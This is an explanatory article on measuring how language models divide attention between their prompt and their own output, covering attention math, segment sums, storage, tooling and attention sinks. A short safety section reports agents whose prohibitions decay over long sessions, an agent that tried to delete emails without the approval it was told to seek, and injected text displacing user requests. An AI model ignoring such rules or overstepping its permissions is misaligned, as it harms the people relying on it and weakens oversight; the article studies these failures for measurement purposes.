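# Measuring how a language model divides its attention between its prompt and its own earlier output

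## What attention weights are, and three meanings of "weighting the prompt"

Attention weights are numbers that a language model computes each time it processes a word or word fragment. Each weight sets the share that one earlier piece of text contributes to that step. The text a chatbot works on contains both the instructions it received and the answer it has produced so far, so researchers can add up the weights on each part to see how the model divides its attention between its prompt and its own earlier output at each step. They use these sums to study whether a long answer still depends on the instructions at its start, or whether text planted in a web page has displaced the user's request. The sums are easy to compute but harder to interpret, partly because people use "the model weights its prompt less" for three different claims, each of which needs its own measurement.

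### How a model produces text

The models discussed here are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Chatbots use a later, decoder-only version, in which one stack of layers processes the prompt and answer as a single sequence. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard architecture for OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

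Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector has 512 numbers in the 2017 transformer and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. It then passes through the model's layers (28 in Llama-3.2-3B), and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and treat it as a communication channel. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

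Each layer has attention heads and a feedforward network. The heads work in parallel, copying information from the vectors at earlier positions into the vector at the current one. The feedforward network then transforms each position's vector without access to the others. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formalizes this division as a proposition about the residual stream. Anything the prompt contributes to a new token must therefore have passed through some attention head, either at this step or at an earlier one, which is the reason for looking at attention.

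After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw that follows those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, describe the loop, which in compact notation is

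$$t_k \sim P(\text{next token} \mid x_{1:N},\ t_{1:k-1}),$$

where $x_{1:N}$ stands for the prompt tokens and $t_{1:k-1}$ for the tokens generated so far. $N$ stays fixed during a response while $k$ grows. The model has no separate compartment for its own words, which come back in through the same input as the instructions.

In practice the software keeps intermediate results for old tokens in a cache, so only the newest token triggers fresh computation. The weights that bear on the choice of $t_k$ therefore belong to the position of $t_{k-1}$. (This shift by one is easy to get wrong when matching weights to words.)

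### The calculation inside one head

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the calculation for a single head. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at the current position $i$ as it enters the layer. The head multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head also has a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$, and a value, $v_j = x_j W_V$. Query and key serve for matching, and the value is the content that the head passes on if the match is good. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes every score positive and divides by the total:

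$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad j \le i.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large dot products left the softmax with gradients too small for good training. The head then adds its result to the residual stream at position $i$:

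$$\text{head output} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O,$$

with $W_O$ another learned matrix. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share between 0 and 1 that this head gives to token $j$ when the model processes token $i$.

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It prevents each position from attending to later ones, so the answer can depend on the prompt, but the vectors at the prompt positions are unaffected by the answer.

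The division in the softmax makes a head's weights over all visible tokens sum to one, so when one part of the context gains weight, the rest loses the same amount. Suppose a head has three visible tokens, all from the prompt, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then appends a token of its own, and the next query gives the old tokens the same scores as before and the new token a score of 2. The weights become 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The prompt's total has dropped from 1 to 0.6, even though the query matches the prompt as well as before.

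Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's choice of which tokens to take information from is separable from what information it takes and how it writes it. In the formulas, the query and key matrices determine the source, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine the content. A weight of 0.4 on a token therefore identifies a source but not the information taken from it.

### Dividing the context into segments

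There are too many weights to read one by one, so researchers label stretches of the context as segments and add up the weights on each. For example, a shop might use the system prompt to instruct its support assistant to be polite and never promise a refund. A customer writes about a faulty kettle, and the model replies by asking for the order number. The customer supplies it and asks how long there is to return the kettle, and the shop's software pastes in the returns policy, which allows thirty days. In its second reply, the model has so far written "You can return it within 30".

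This context has five segments. The system prompt holds the shop's instructions, the user messages are the customer's two turns, and the returns policy is a supplied document. The request for the order number is an earlier reply, which the model wrote but which was already fixed when the current response began. The unfinished sentence is the model's own output and the only segment that grows during the response. The context also contains formatting tokens, which mark where each turn starts and who is speaking, and a researcher has to decide where to count them. "Prompt" usually means everything in place before the response began, although studies of models that take images often count the image separately.

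The attention mass on a segment $S$ is the sum of the weights on its tokens, and the masses of all segments again sum to one:

$$M_S(i) = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}, \qquad \sum_S M_S(i) = 1.$$

Averaging over heads and layers preserves that total. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, recorded such averages while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 200 short replies to people describing emotional events. System instructions and formatting received 44.7% of the attention, the very first token 34.8%, the model's own output 14.7%, and the user's message 5.8%. The first token's large share is common. Such a token, called an attention sink, receives large weights but contributes little content. The replies were at most 50 tokens long, so the model's own output had little room to accumulate attention.

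*RAVE* (Leng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked attention to four segments (system prompt, image, question and answer) in two of Alibaba's Qwen vision-language models. As the answer got longer, its share of attention grew and the image's share shrank. Because the total is fixed, these two trends are largely the same finding, and reporting both provides less evidence than it may seem. In one of the models, the default system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also kept a noticeable share throughout, although it is almost irrelevant to the task.

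### Three claims in one phrase

If a study reports that a model weights its prompt less at the end of a long answer than at the beginning, the claim may be about attention mass, meaning that the weights on prompt tokens add up to a smaller share of the total. Anyone who can record the weights can check this by summing them.

It may instead be a claim that less of the prompt's information reaches the tokens now being written. Attention mass is a poor measure of this because prompt information can travel by two routes. Suppose the support assistant next tells the customer the last date for the return. To work out the date, it needs the figure thirty, which it can read from the policy (the direct path) or from the "30" in its own previous sentence (a relay). With the relay, mass on the policy can fall to almost nothing while the policy's content is still in use. Measuring the information carried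 requires examining the vectors themselves or tracing contributions through the layers. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a property from the residual stream. Bollepally and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten emotions a text described. The best one was right 63.6% of the time on new examples, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words. Such a probe shows that information is present at some point in the network, but not whether the model uses it.

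The remaining claim is that the prompt now has less causal effect on the output, so changing the prompt would change the output less. Ferrando and colleagues describe the simplest test, which is to remove an input token and measure how much the probability of the next output token changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the research in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that observed attention patterns provide correlational evidence and that causal claims require an intervention. The measured effect can also depend on when the prompt is changed. Changing the policy from thirty days to fourteen before the assistant starts its answer should change the return date, but the date may well stay the same if the assistant has already written "30".

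Information can also be present without having the effect it should. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests whether a model still follows the constraints it remembers when a user applies ordinary social pressure, and treats this as separate from access to the context. The support assistant might be able to repeat the no-refund rule word for word and still promise an insistent customer a refund.

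*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* by Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) shows how widely the measurements can differ. It studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they decide. In one task the model chose a navigation command in an underground car park, and in the other it plotted a path towards a target on an open road. The share of attention on the model's own output was nearly the same in both, at 47.46% and 46.85%. The researchers then replaced the written reasoning with padding of equal length and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct decision, which was 1.81 for navigation and 0.09 for path plotting. If the logarithms are natural, the reasoning multiplied the probability of the right command about sixfold and that of the right path by less than 1.1. The mismatch was smaller for the image, which received slightly less attention in the path task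 (17.21% against 17.96%), although replacing it with a black frame caused about twice the drop (0.48 against 0.25). A command and a list of coordinates are different kinds of output, so the drops are not quite comparable between tasks. Even so, two attention shares that differ by less than one percentage point seem a poor basis for predicting a twentyfold gap.

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, separated mass from information more directly. In eight vision-language models, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens, then declined as attention to the models' own text rose. They then deleted every image token from the cache partway through the response, which reduced the mass on the image to zero from that point on. On WeMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures, deletion after 50 tokens cut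 the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 72.3% to 64.6%, while deletion after 200 tokens left it at 71.7%. By that stage the model no longer needed the image tokens, presumably because the question tokens and the text it had already written held the information it needed from them. The answer still depended on the image, but indirectly, through these other tokens.

Part of the recovery at 200 tokens comes from short answers, because the accuracy figures include answers that had already ended before the deletion point and so could not be affected. Recovery was also incomplete on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, where the 32B model of the same family scored 51.6% without deletion, 27.9% with deletion after 50 tokens and 46.0% with deletion after 200.

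### Why the question matters for safety

An operator usually states a safety rule once, near the start of the context, while the output it governs keeps growing. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes robot-control sessions that run for hundreds of steps, so that by the time the arm nears an obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens separate it from the instruction to avoid it. Rules can weaken under such conditions, which is a form of instruction drift. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents three requirements and five prohibitions for a software-debugging job. Even with no attacker involved, the prohibitions weakened as the conversation lengthened while the requirements held, so an overseer who checked only the requirements would have seen nothing wrong. Attention mass does not measure whether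 a rule still has a causal effect, which is what the operator wants to know, although it is attractive as a warning signal because the model already computes attention weights at every step. In some failures, the rule's tokens are no longer in the context, so there is no attention to them to measure. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported that an agent connected to her inbox had tried to delete emails despite an instruction to seek approval first. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long history to make room.

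## Recording attention during generation and plotting it

Chat software normally discards attention weights as soon as each head has used them, so to plot them, a researcher must run the model with software that keeps them. Researchers usually start with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and load it through Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face.

### From a model to labelled weights

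The library offers several implementations of attention, which perform the same computation in different ways, as Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains. The basic one, eager attention, forms the whole matrix of weights in memory, with a row for each current token and a column for each token it can attend to. Faster ones such as FlashAttention work through the matrix in small blocks and never hold all of it, so they have no matrix to return. The researcher therefore selects eager attention when loading the model and asks for the weights as part of the output. (With a faster implementation, the same request can produce an empty entry for every layer.)

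The model can then generate its answer as usual. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the recorded attention has one entry per generated token, and each entry contains one block of weights per layer for all its heads. The first entry is much larger than the others because it has a row for every prompt token, but only the last row for each head is from the position that predicts the first token of the answer. With caching on, each later entry has one row per head.

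The alternative is teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed text in place of the tokens it would have sampled. The software can then process the prompt and answer in one pass. Because of the causal mask, each row of attention weights is the same, apart from rounding, as it would have been during generation. Teacher forcing also allows controlled comparisons, since a researcher can put the same reply to the kettle customer after two different system prompts and see how the weights change. But if the model would never have written that text, the weights describe a situation that would not arise in use.

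Replay also saves time. *vLLM Lens* reports that Transformers is roughly ten times slower than vLLM, a program for running models at high speed. It therefore makes sense to generate the answers with software like vLLM and use eager attention only for the replay. The researcher should save each answer as token IDs, since tokenizing the text again may not give the original tokens.

Every column then needs a segment label. Labelling is fiddly because the software inserts formatting tokens according to a chat template. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) labelled the contexts of two families of vision-language models. LLaVA-OneVision puts the image before the text and the instruction, whereas Qwen2.5-VL starts with a system prompt and puts the image last, so a script that assigns labels by position for one family mislabels the other. Gupta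 and colleagues gave the formatting tokens their own segments and separated the current token from the earlier output. Under the definitions used here, the current token belongs to the model's own output, except at the first step, when it is the last formatting token of the prompt.

Searching the context for a segment's text is risky because the same words can occur twice, for example when the shop's system prompt quotes the returns policy. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) instead computes the boundaries from fixed positions in the template. It then checks automatically that no segment is empty and that each segment's tokens, turned back into text, match the intended passage. Another easy check is that the masses of all segments add up to one at every step. If they don't, the script has missed some tokens or counted them twice.

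### How much to store

The first token of the answer depends on $N$ weights per head, one for each prompt token, and each later token adds one more. For an answer of $T$ tokens, each head produces

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}(N+k-1) = NT + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

weights. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, give the number of heads in three StarCoder2 models, which write computer code: 720, 1,152 and 1,920 for the versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. With a prompt of 3,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, each head produces 3,499,500 weights. The 1,152 heads of the middle model produce about 4.03 billion, which take up 8.1 GB at two bytes each. A replay that keeps the full square matrices, including the rows for the prompt and the zeros above the diagonal, needs 36.9 GB. For a prompt and answer ten times as long, a model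 with this many heads and no limit on how far back they can attend would need about a hundred times as much.

Most plots use only the segment sums. Storing sums for six segments (the five in the kettle conversation, plus formatting) takes 6.9 million numbers for the same answer, or 14 MB, nearly 600 times less than the 8.1 GB. The size no longer depends on the length of the prompt and grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

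To get this saving, the researcher has to add up the weights while the model runs. Hugging Face's Transformers library accepts custom attention functions, so the researcher can write one that computes a layer's weights, saves the sums and drops the matrix before the next layer starts. Hugging Face warns that the library passes no mask unless the researcher also registers a matching mask function. Without a mask, tokens in a replay could attend to later ones, which would produce nonzero weights above the diagonal.

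A researcher can get the sums without forming the matrix. This involves running the attention function a second time with each value vector replaced by a label, 1 for tokens in the segment and 0 for the rest. The resulting weighted sum is the segment's attention mass. This method also works with optimized code, but it requires an extra attention computation in each layer.

Starting with narrow segments, perhaps one per sentence, is safer because sums can be merged later but not split. Someone who stored one number for the whole system prompt would have to run the model again to measure attention to the no-refund rule alone. Katzy and colleagues needed complete matrices, so they saved space by cutting every context to 256 tokens and keeping a quarter of the heads from each layer.

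### Where the weights are out of reach

Companies that offer a model only through an online service don't normally return its attention weights. Gupta and Tembey note that their methods need more access than an outside monitor has, although an operator who runs an open-weight model has it. Outsiders therefore have to extrapolate from open models to closed ones. Developers can examine their own models directly. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic examined individual heads of Claude Haiku 3.5.

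Attention records are incomplete for some open models because only some of their layers use full attention. In one such hybrid, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gupta and Tembey could read weights from only every fourth layer, ten in all. The remaining layers carry information forward without an attention matrix. Prompt information can pass through them unrecorded, so a low attention mass on the prompt is weaker evidence that the model has stopped using it than it would be in an ordinary transformer.

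Sliding-window layers do produce attention weights, but each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Once the prompt has moved out of the window, its share of attention in those layers is zero. The prompt's average share over all layers would then fall as the answer grew, even if the full-attention layers behaved as before, so it is better to plot the two kinds of layer separately.

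### Averaging, single heads and selected heads

With $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the average attention mass on segment $S$ at position $i$ is

$$\bar M_S(i) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in S} a^{(l,h)}_{ij},$$

where $a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the weight from head $h$ of layer $l$. Gupta and colleagues use this formula. It gives a single curve per segment and requires no choice of heads, which makes it hard to manipulate.

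However, the average can hide a large change in a few heads. Suppose that the attention mass on the system prompt drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in 12 of 1,152 heads. The average falls by only 0.008, which is too small to notice on a plot. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, and the formula counts every head equally, regardless of how much it adds to the residual stream.

Gupta and colleagues tested for cancellation by splitting the layers of two 7-billion-parameter models into early, middle and late groups. The late layers had the sharpest peaks and the early layers were much flatter, but the groups tended to rise and fall together, and the researchers concluded that the average was a fair summary. This supports averaging over layers on the one task they checked, but it is weaker support for averaging over heads, because each group was already an average over hundreds of heads.

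Reporting a single head avoids the dilution, but it is hard to know what that head does in general, and a label based on one task may not apply to another. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, it also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question.

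A researcher who tests all 1,152 heads for a falling prompt share at the 5% level can expect about 58 to pass by chance, and a plot of the steepest will look convincing. Choosing the heads on one set of texts and measuring them on another avoids this problem. Gupta and Tembey did this for injected instructions, choosing 19 heads in one model and 12 in another from short synthetic examples before they scored their main test set. I would trust a plot of a few heads much more if its caption identified the texts used to choose them.

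### What each plot can show

A heatmap displays one head's attention matrix, with current tokens down the side and the tokens they attend to along the top. In the row that produces "30" in the support assistant's reply, a bright cell under "thirty" in the returns policy would show that this head attended to the right passage. A few tokens usually take most of the weight, so the other cells look black on an ordinary colour scale. Katzy and colleagues plotted the logarithms of the weights, which keeps their order but makes the small ones visible. Diagonal bands, vertical stripes and square blocks then appeared, and few of these patterns remained when they fed the model random tokens. However, a reader cannot judge attention mass by eye on a logarithmic scale, because a wide area of faint cells may add up to very little. Heatmaps also become unreadable for long texts, because 4,000 tokens make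 a grid of 16 million cells for each head.

A bright cell can also mislead because the vector at a position may hold information from other positions. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A heatmap alone would not have shown that the weight depended on the copied information and not on the word "a".

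To see change over time, researchers plot one line per segment, with generation steps on the horizontal axis. Such a plot can show when attention to the policy rises, but not which sentences of the policy or which heads account for the rise. Peaks also need careful interpretation. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, attention to the image was high at the step that produced "strawberry" and again at the next step, when "strawberry" was the input. They also subtracted each segment's mean over all steps and examples, which flattened the line for the first token from about 0.3 to near zero. This makes changes easier to see, but readers can no longer tell how large a share of attention each segment received.

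Averaging such lines over many answers also makes them harder to interpret, because step 50 may fall in the middle of one answer and at the end of another, and only the long answers contribute to the right-hand side of the plot. A bar chart that groups output tokens by role, such as the name of an object or the start of a new task, avoids this by averaging only tokens with the same role. However, a person or another model must assign the roles correctly, and the chart works best when all answers follow a set format.

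A layer-by-head grid has one cell per head, coloured by a quantity such as the head's average prompt share. It shows where in the network a pattern occurs, but not when during generation. Katzy and colleagues used grids to show which heads helped a classifier predict whether a code completion was correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, on data where half the completions were correct. A small number of heads contributed most to its predictions, and these heads differed between tasks, so a grid from one task is a poor guide to another.

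### Software

The best-known viewer is BertViz, which Vig (2019) presented for the early models BERT and GPT-2 in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Its three views show the heads in one layer, all heads across all layers, and how individual numbers in the queries and keys produce the weights. It accepts the weights of most Hugging Face models, but Vig designed it for short inputs, and it may run slowly on long texts or large models, according to ecosyste.ms' *BertViz*. It is therefore more useful for inspecting a sentence than for following a long answer.

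Newer tools focus on extracting values from the model. TransformerLens used to rebuild each model in its own code, which delayed support for new ones. Since version 3.0, released in April 2026, it has wrapped the original Hugging Face model instead. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) counts 48 supported architectures but calls the support for hybrid models rough and preliminary. Users can store only chosen quantities, such as the attention weights of a few layers, with a filter described in TransformerLens' *The Hook System*.

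With nnsight, a researcher can read or change any of a model's internal values, either on a local machine or, for models too large for it, on remote hardware (PyPI, *nnsight*). The nnterp package adds uniform names across models, and its *Advanced Features* page shows how to read one layer's attention weights, set those on the first token to zero and rescale the rest. Anthropic has released HeadVis, an open-source interface for browsing attention heads, with a demonstration on all heads of Google's Gemma 3 1B. To examine another model, users must supply the code that computes its attention weights.

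## Choosing a measure that is not fooled by length

The attention mass on the prompt can fall simply because the answer has grown longer. Researchers have several ways to allow for this, and the choice can change the direction of the measured trend as well as its size.

### Shares, baselines and averages

Attention mass is the simplest measure. The prompt share sets the mass on the prompt against the mass on the model's own output:

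$$P = \frac{M_{\text{prompt}}}{M_{\text{prompt}} + M_{\text{own}}}.$$

If every token counts as either prompt or earlier output, the denominator is 1 and the prompt share equals the attention mass on the prompt. The two measures differ when a researcher excludes some tokens, such as the formatting or the first token.

The uniform baseline is the prompt share of an imaginary head that gives every visible token the same weight. With $N$ prompt tokens and $G$ generated tokens, it is

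$$U = \frac{N}{N+G}.$$

For a prompt of 200 tokens, $U$ is 0.995 after one generated token, 0.5 after 200 and 0.2 after 800. Dividing $P$ by $U$ shows whether the prompt receives more or less attention than its length alone would give it. However, $P/U$ can't exceed $1/U$, which rises from 1.005 after one generated token to 5 after 800. Part of a rise in $P/U$ may come from this rising limit.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, introduced the lookback ratio as the input to a detector of statements that a source text does not support. For each head and each step, it compares the average weight per prompt token with the average weight per generated token:

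$$\text{LR} = \frac{M_{\text{prompt}}/N}{M_{\text{prompt}}/N + M_{\text{own}}/G}.$$

A ratio of 0.5 means that the average prompt token and the average generated token receive the same weight. The ratio is undefined at the first step, when $G$ is zero. An easy mistake is to use sums instead of averages, which gives the prompt share.

A little algebra connects the three quantities:

$$\frac{\text{LR}}{1-\text{LR}} = \frac{P/(1-P)}{U/(1-U)}.$$

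When all three are converted to odds, the lookback ratio equals the prompt share $P$ divided by the uniform baseline $U$. The lookback ratio is therefore above 0.5 exactly when $P$ is above $U$. Given the same attention weights, the lookback ratio and the prompt share differ only because of the token counts.

### Spread and distance

Two other measures ignore segments altogether. Attention entropy describes how widely a head spreads its weights:

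$$H = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H$ of the attention weights is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. It is measured in nats, and $e^H$ gives a rough effective number of tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026) report in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that entropy in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, fell from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23, or from about 50 effective tokens to about 2. They interpret the decline as gradual refinement. Entropy alone can't confirm this, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on an irrelevant token also has low entropy.

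The centre of mass of attention measures how far back a head attends on average. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, used it to compare a model before and after training to prioritise its system prompt. Counting positions from zero, they define the relative distance of token $j$ from the current token $i$ as $(i-j)/i$, which is 0 for the current token and 1 for the first. The centre of mass is the weighted average

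$$C = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\frac{i-j}{i}.$$

A single token can distort a measure of how attention changes with distance. Dangal and Shakya plotted the average attention weight on a token against its distance from the current one, up to 100 tokens back. In GPT-2, the weight was 91% lower at a distance of 95 than at a distance of 5, but only 15% lower at 100. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the weight at 100 was about 3.7 times the weight at 5. These jumps occurred because the token 100 places back was the first in the text in some samples, and its weight was large enough to distort the average. They dropped that point from their analysis.

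### How attention sinks came to light

The first token in those samples was an attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across sinks while trying to save memory, and named them in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 5,158. It was 5.40 when the cache held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The opening words of a book are unlikely to be that informative tens of thousands of tokens later, so the researchers replaced them with four line breaks. Perplexity was then 5.60, so the model needed some tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which.

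Vig, who built BertViz, had already called this pattern "null attention" in 2019, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

Sink size varies greatly between models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues measured an average of 46.7% in a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one of its layers. Barbero and colleagues report almost 80% for Llama 3.1 405B on a typical prompt. Comparing raw prompt mass between such models would mostly mean comparing their sinks.

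Tests for sinks can also depend on length. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if its weight on the first token, averaged over all positions, exceeds 0.3. Fewer heads tend to pass this test as texts get longer, so they fixed the length at 64 tokens. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads passed on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

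*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a different test. It adds up the attention a token receives from every position and compares that total with the average over tokens, using a threshold as high as 1,000 times the average. Because the weights at each position sum to one, the average total is always 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With that threshold, a text of under 1,000 tokens can't contain a sink, and a first token with a constant weight of 0.40 would qualify only after 2,500 tokens.

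Because a sink must also contribute little content, a large weight on "thirty" in the returns policy would probably not count as one. Sinks can also occur after the first token. Xiao and colleagues found that restoring only the first token reduced Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 3,360 to 11.88, and restoring four reduced it to 9.59, so the model was using more than one sink. Su and colleagues also list punctuation and other tokens with little meaning as sinks. If a full stop in the assistant's reply becomes a sink, the attention weight on it counts towards the model's own output.

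### Why sinks form

The most common explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. In that case, the head can place its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the start token, which had the smallest value vector in their example.

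Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned this intuition into a theorem about a simple task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero elsewhere. If the model put weight on ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, it could output zero only by shrinking their value vectors to nearly nothing, but it needs those same vectors to compute the average at the trigger. The weight therefore has to go to the first token, which has no content to preserve. In a single-layer softmax model, as the error approaches zero, the weight on the first token approaches 1 at every position other than the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one, can solve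 the task with no weight on the first token.

Experiments with other architectures support this account. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately without normalising the scores, and found no attention sinks.

Barbero and colleagues suggest another reason sinks might be useful. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing in a deep model would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. A sink limits this mixing. When they changed one word of Gemma 7B's input from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the start token.

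It is less clear that models need sinks for ordinary language. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced sinks in Llama and Qwen models to early layers that give a few tokens extremely large values. A normalisation step turns these into nearly constant vectors, which heads can easily learn to target. Yet they could suppress either the extreme values or the sinks without making the models worse at predicting text. This is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' view that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. Ran-Milo's proof doesn't resolve the question because it concerns one artificial task.

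The main measurement issue is whether attention to a sink should count as attention to the prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument from recent work on vision-language models that the sink holds global information that affects the output. But under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever follows and can't contain the no-refund rule or anything else from later in the prompt. There is therefore a strong case for leaving it out of the prompt's total. The case is weaker for later sinks, such as a line break after the system prompt, because they may have absorbed information from the text before them.

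### Taking the sink out of the count

The usual remedy is to exclude the first token, the sink, from both the prompt's mass and its token count. This works well for masses already averaged over heads, but can mislead if the researcher computes a share for each head and then averages the shares. Suppose one head gives 0.98 of its attention to the sink, 0.018 to the rest of the prompt and 0.002 to its own output, while another gives none to the sink, 0.2 to the rest of the prompt and 0.8 to its own output. Their prompt shares without the sink are 0.90 and 0.20, which average 0.55. Pooling the masses first gives 0.21. Averaging the shares counts both heads equally, even though the first gives only 0.02 of its attention to tokens other than the sink. Reporting the sink's mass alongside the share makes such cases visible.

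Removing a token from the model's input changes the computation and can worsen the model's predictions, as Xiao and colleagues' perplexities show, whereas excluding it from the count leaves the computation unchanged. Gupta and colleagues appear to have found the opposite effect on performance. When they blocked attention to the first token while two vision-language models named the fruit in a picture and solved a sum, accuracy on the fruit rose from 64.9% to 71.1% in one model and from 64.8% to 67.0% in the other. The answers were at most 25 tokens long, which may be part of the reason. The method may also matter, because Gupta and colleagues define blocking as setting weights to zero after the softmax. If the other weights stayed the same, the heads lost only the first token's small contribution. Removing a token before the softmax instead redistributes its weight among all the others.

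Subtracting each segment's mean, as Gupta and colleagues did for their plots, removes the effect of a steady sink but does not correct for length, because a falling curve falls just as fast after the subtraction. The method also assumes that the sink is steady. Ran-Milo cites a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text, so its sink would grow and shrink in an answer that mixed code with prose.

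Researchers comparing runs should also give them all the same first token. If the software adds no start token, the first word of the system prompt will probably become the sink, and the system prompt's mass will include a large weight unrelated to its instructions. Adding a message before the system prompt would then move that weight to another segment.

Some newer models have a learned sink, a trained parameter that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token, so the weights on the real tokens add up to less than one. A learned sink does not always replace the first token as the main sink. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), a learned sink in the style of OpenAI's GPT-OSS absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

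### One record, two conclusions

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, and the first is a sink with a constant attention weight of 0.40. After 50 generated tokens, the other 199 prompt tokens receive 0.36 of the attention and the model's own output receives 0.24. After 800, these shares are 0.18 and 0.42. Every row of the table except the first excludes the sink. The last two rows also assume that each segment's weight is spread evenly over its tokens.

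| Measure | After 50 tokens | After 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mass on the prompt, sink included | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Prompt share | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Prompt share divided by baseline | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Entropy, in nats | 5.41 | 6.88 |
| Centre of mass (0 = current token, 1 = first) | 0.40 | 0.55 |

As the answer grows, the average weight on a prompt token falls by half, from 0.0018 to 0.0009, but the average weight on a generated token falls by almost 90%, from 0.0048 to 0.0005. Researchers could therefore correctly report either that the prompt gets less attention, because its share halves, or that each prompt token is increasingly favoured relative to generated tokens, because the lookback ratio more than doubles.

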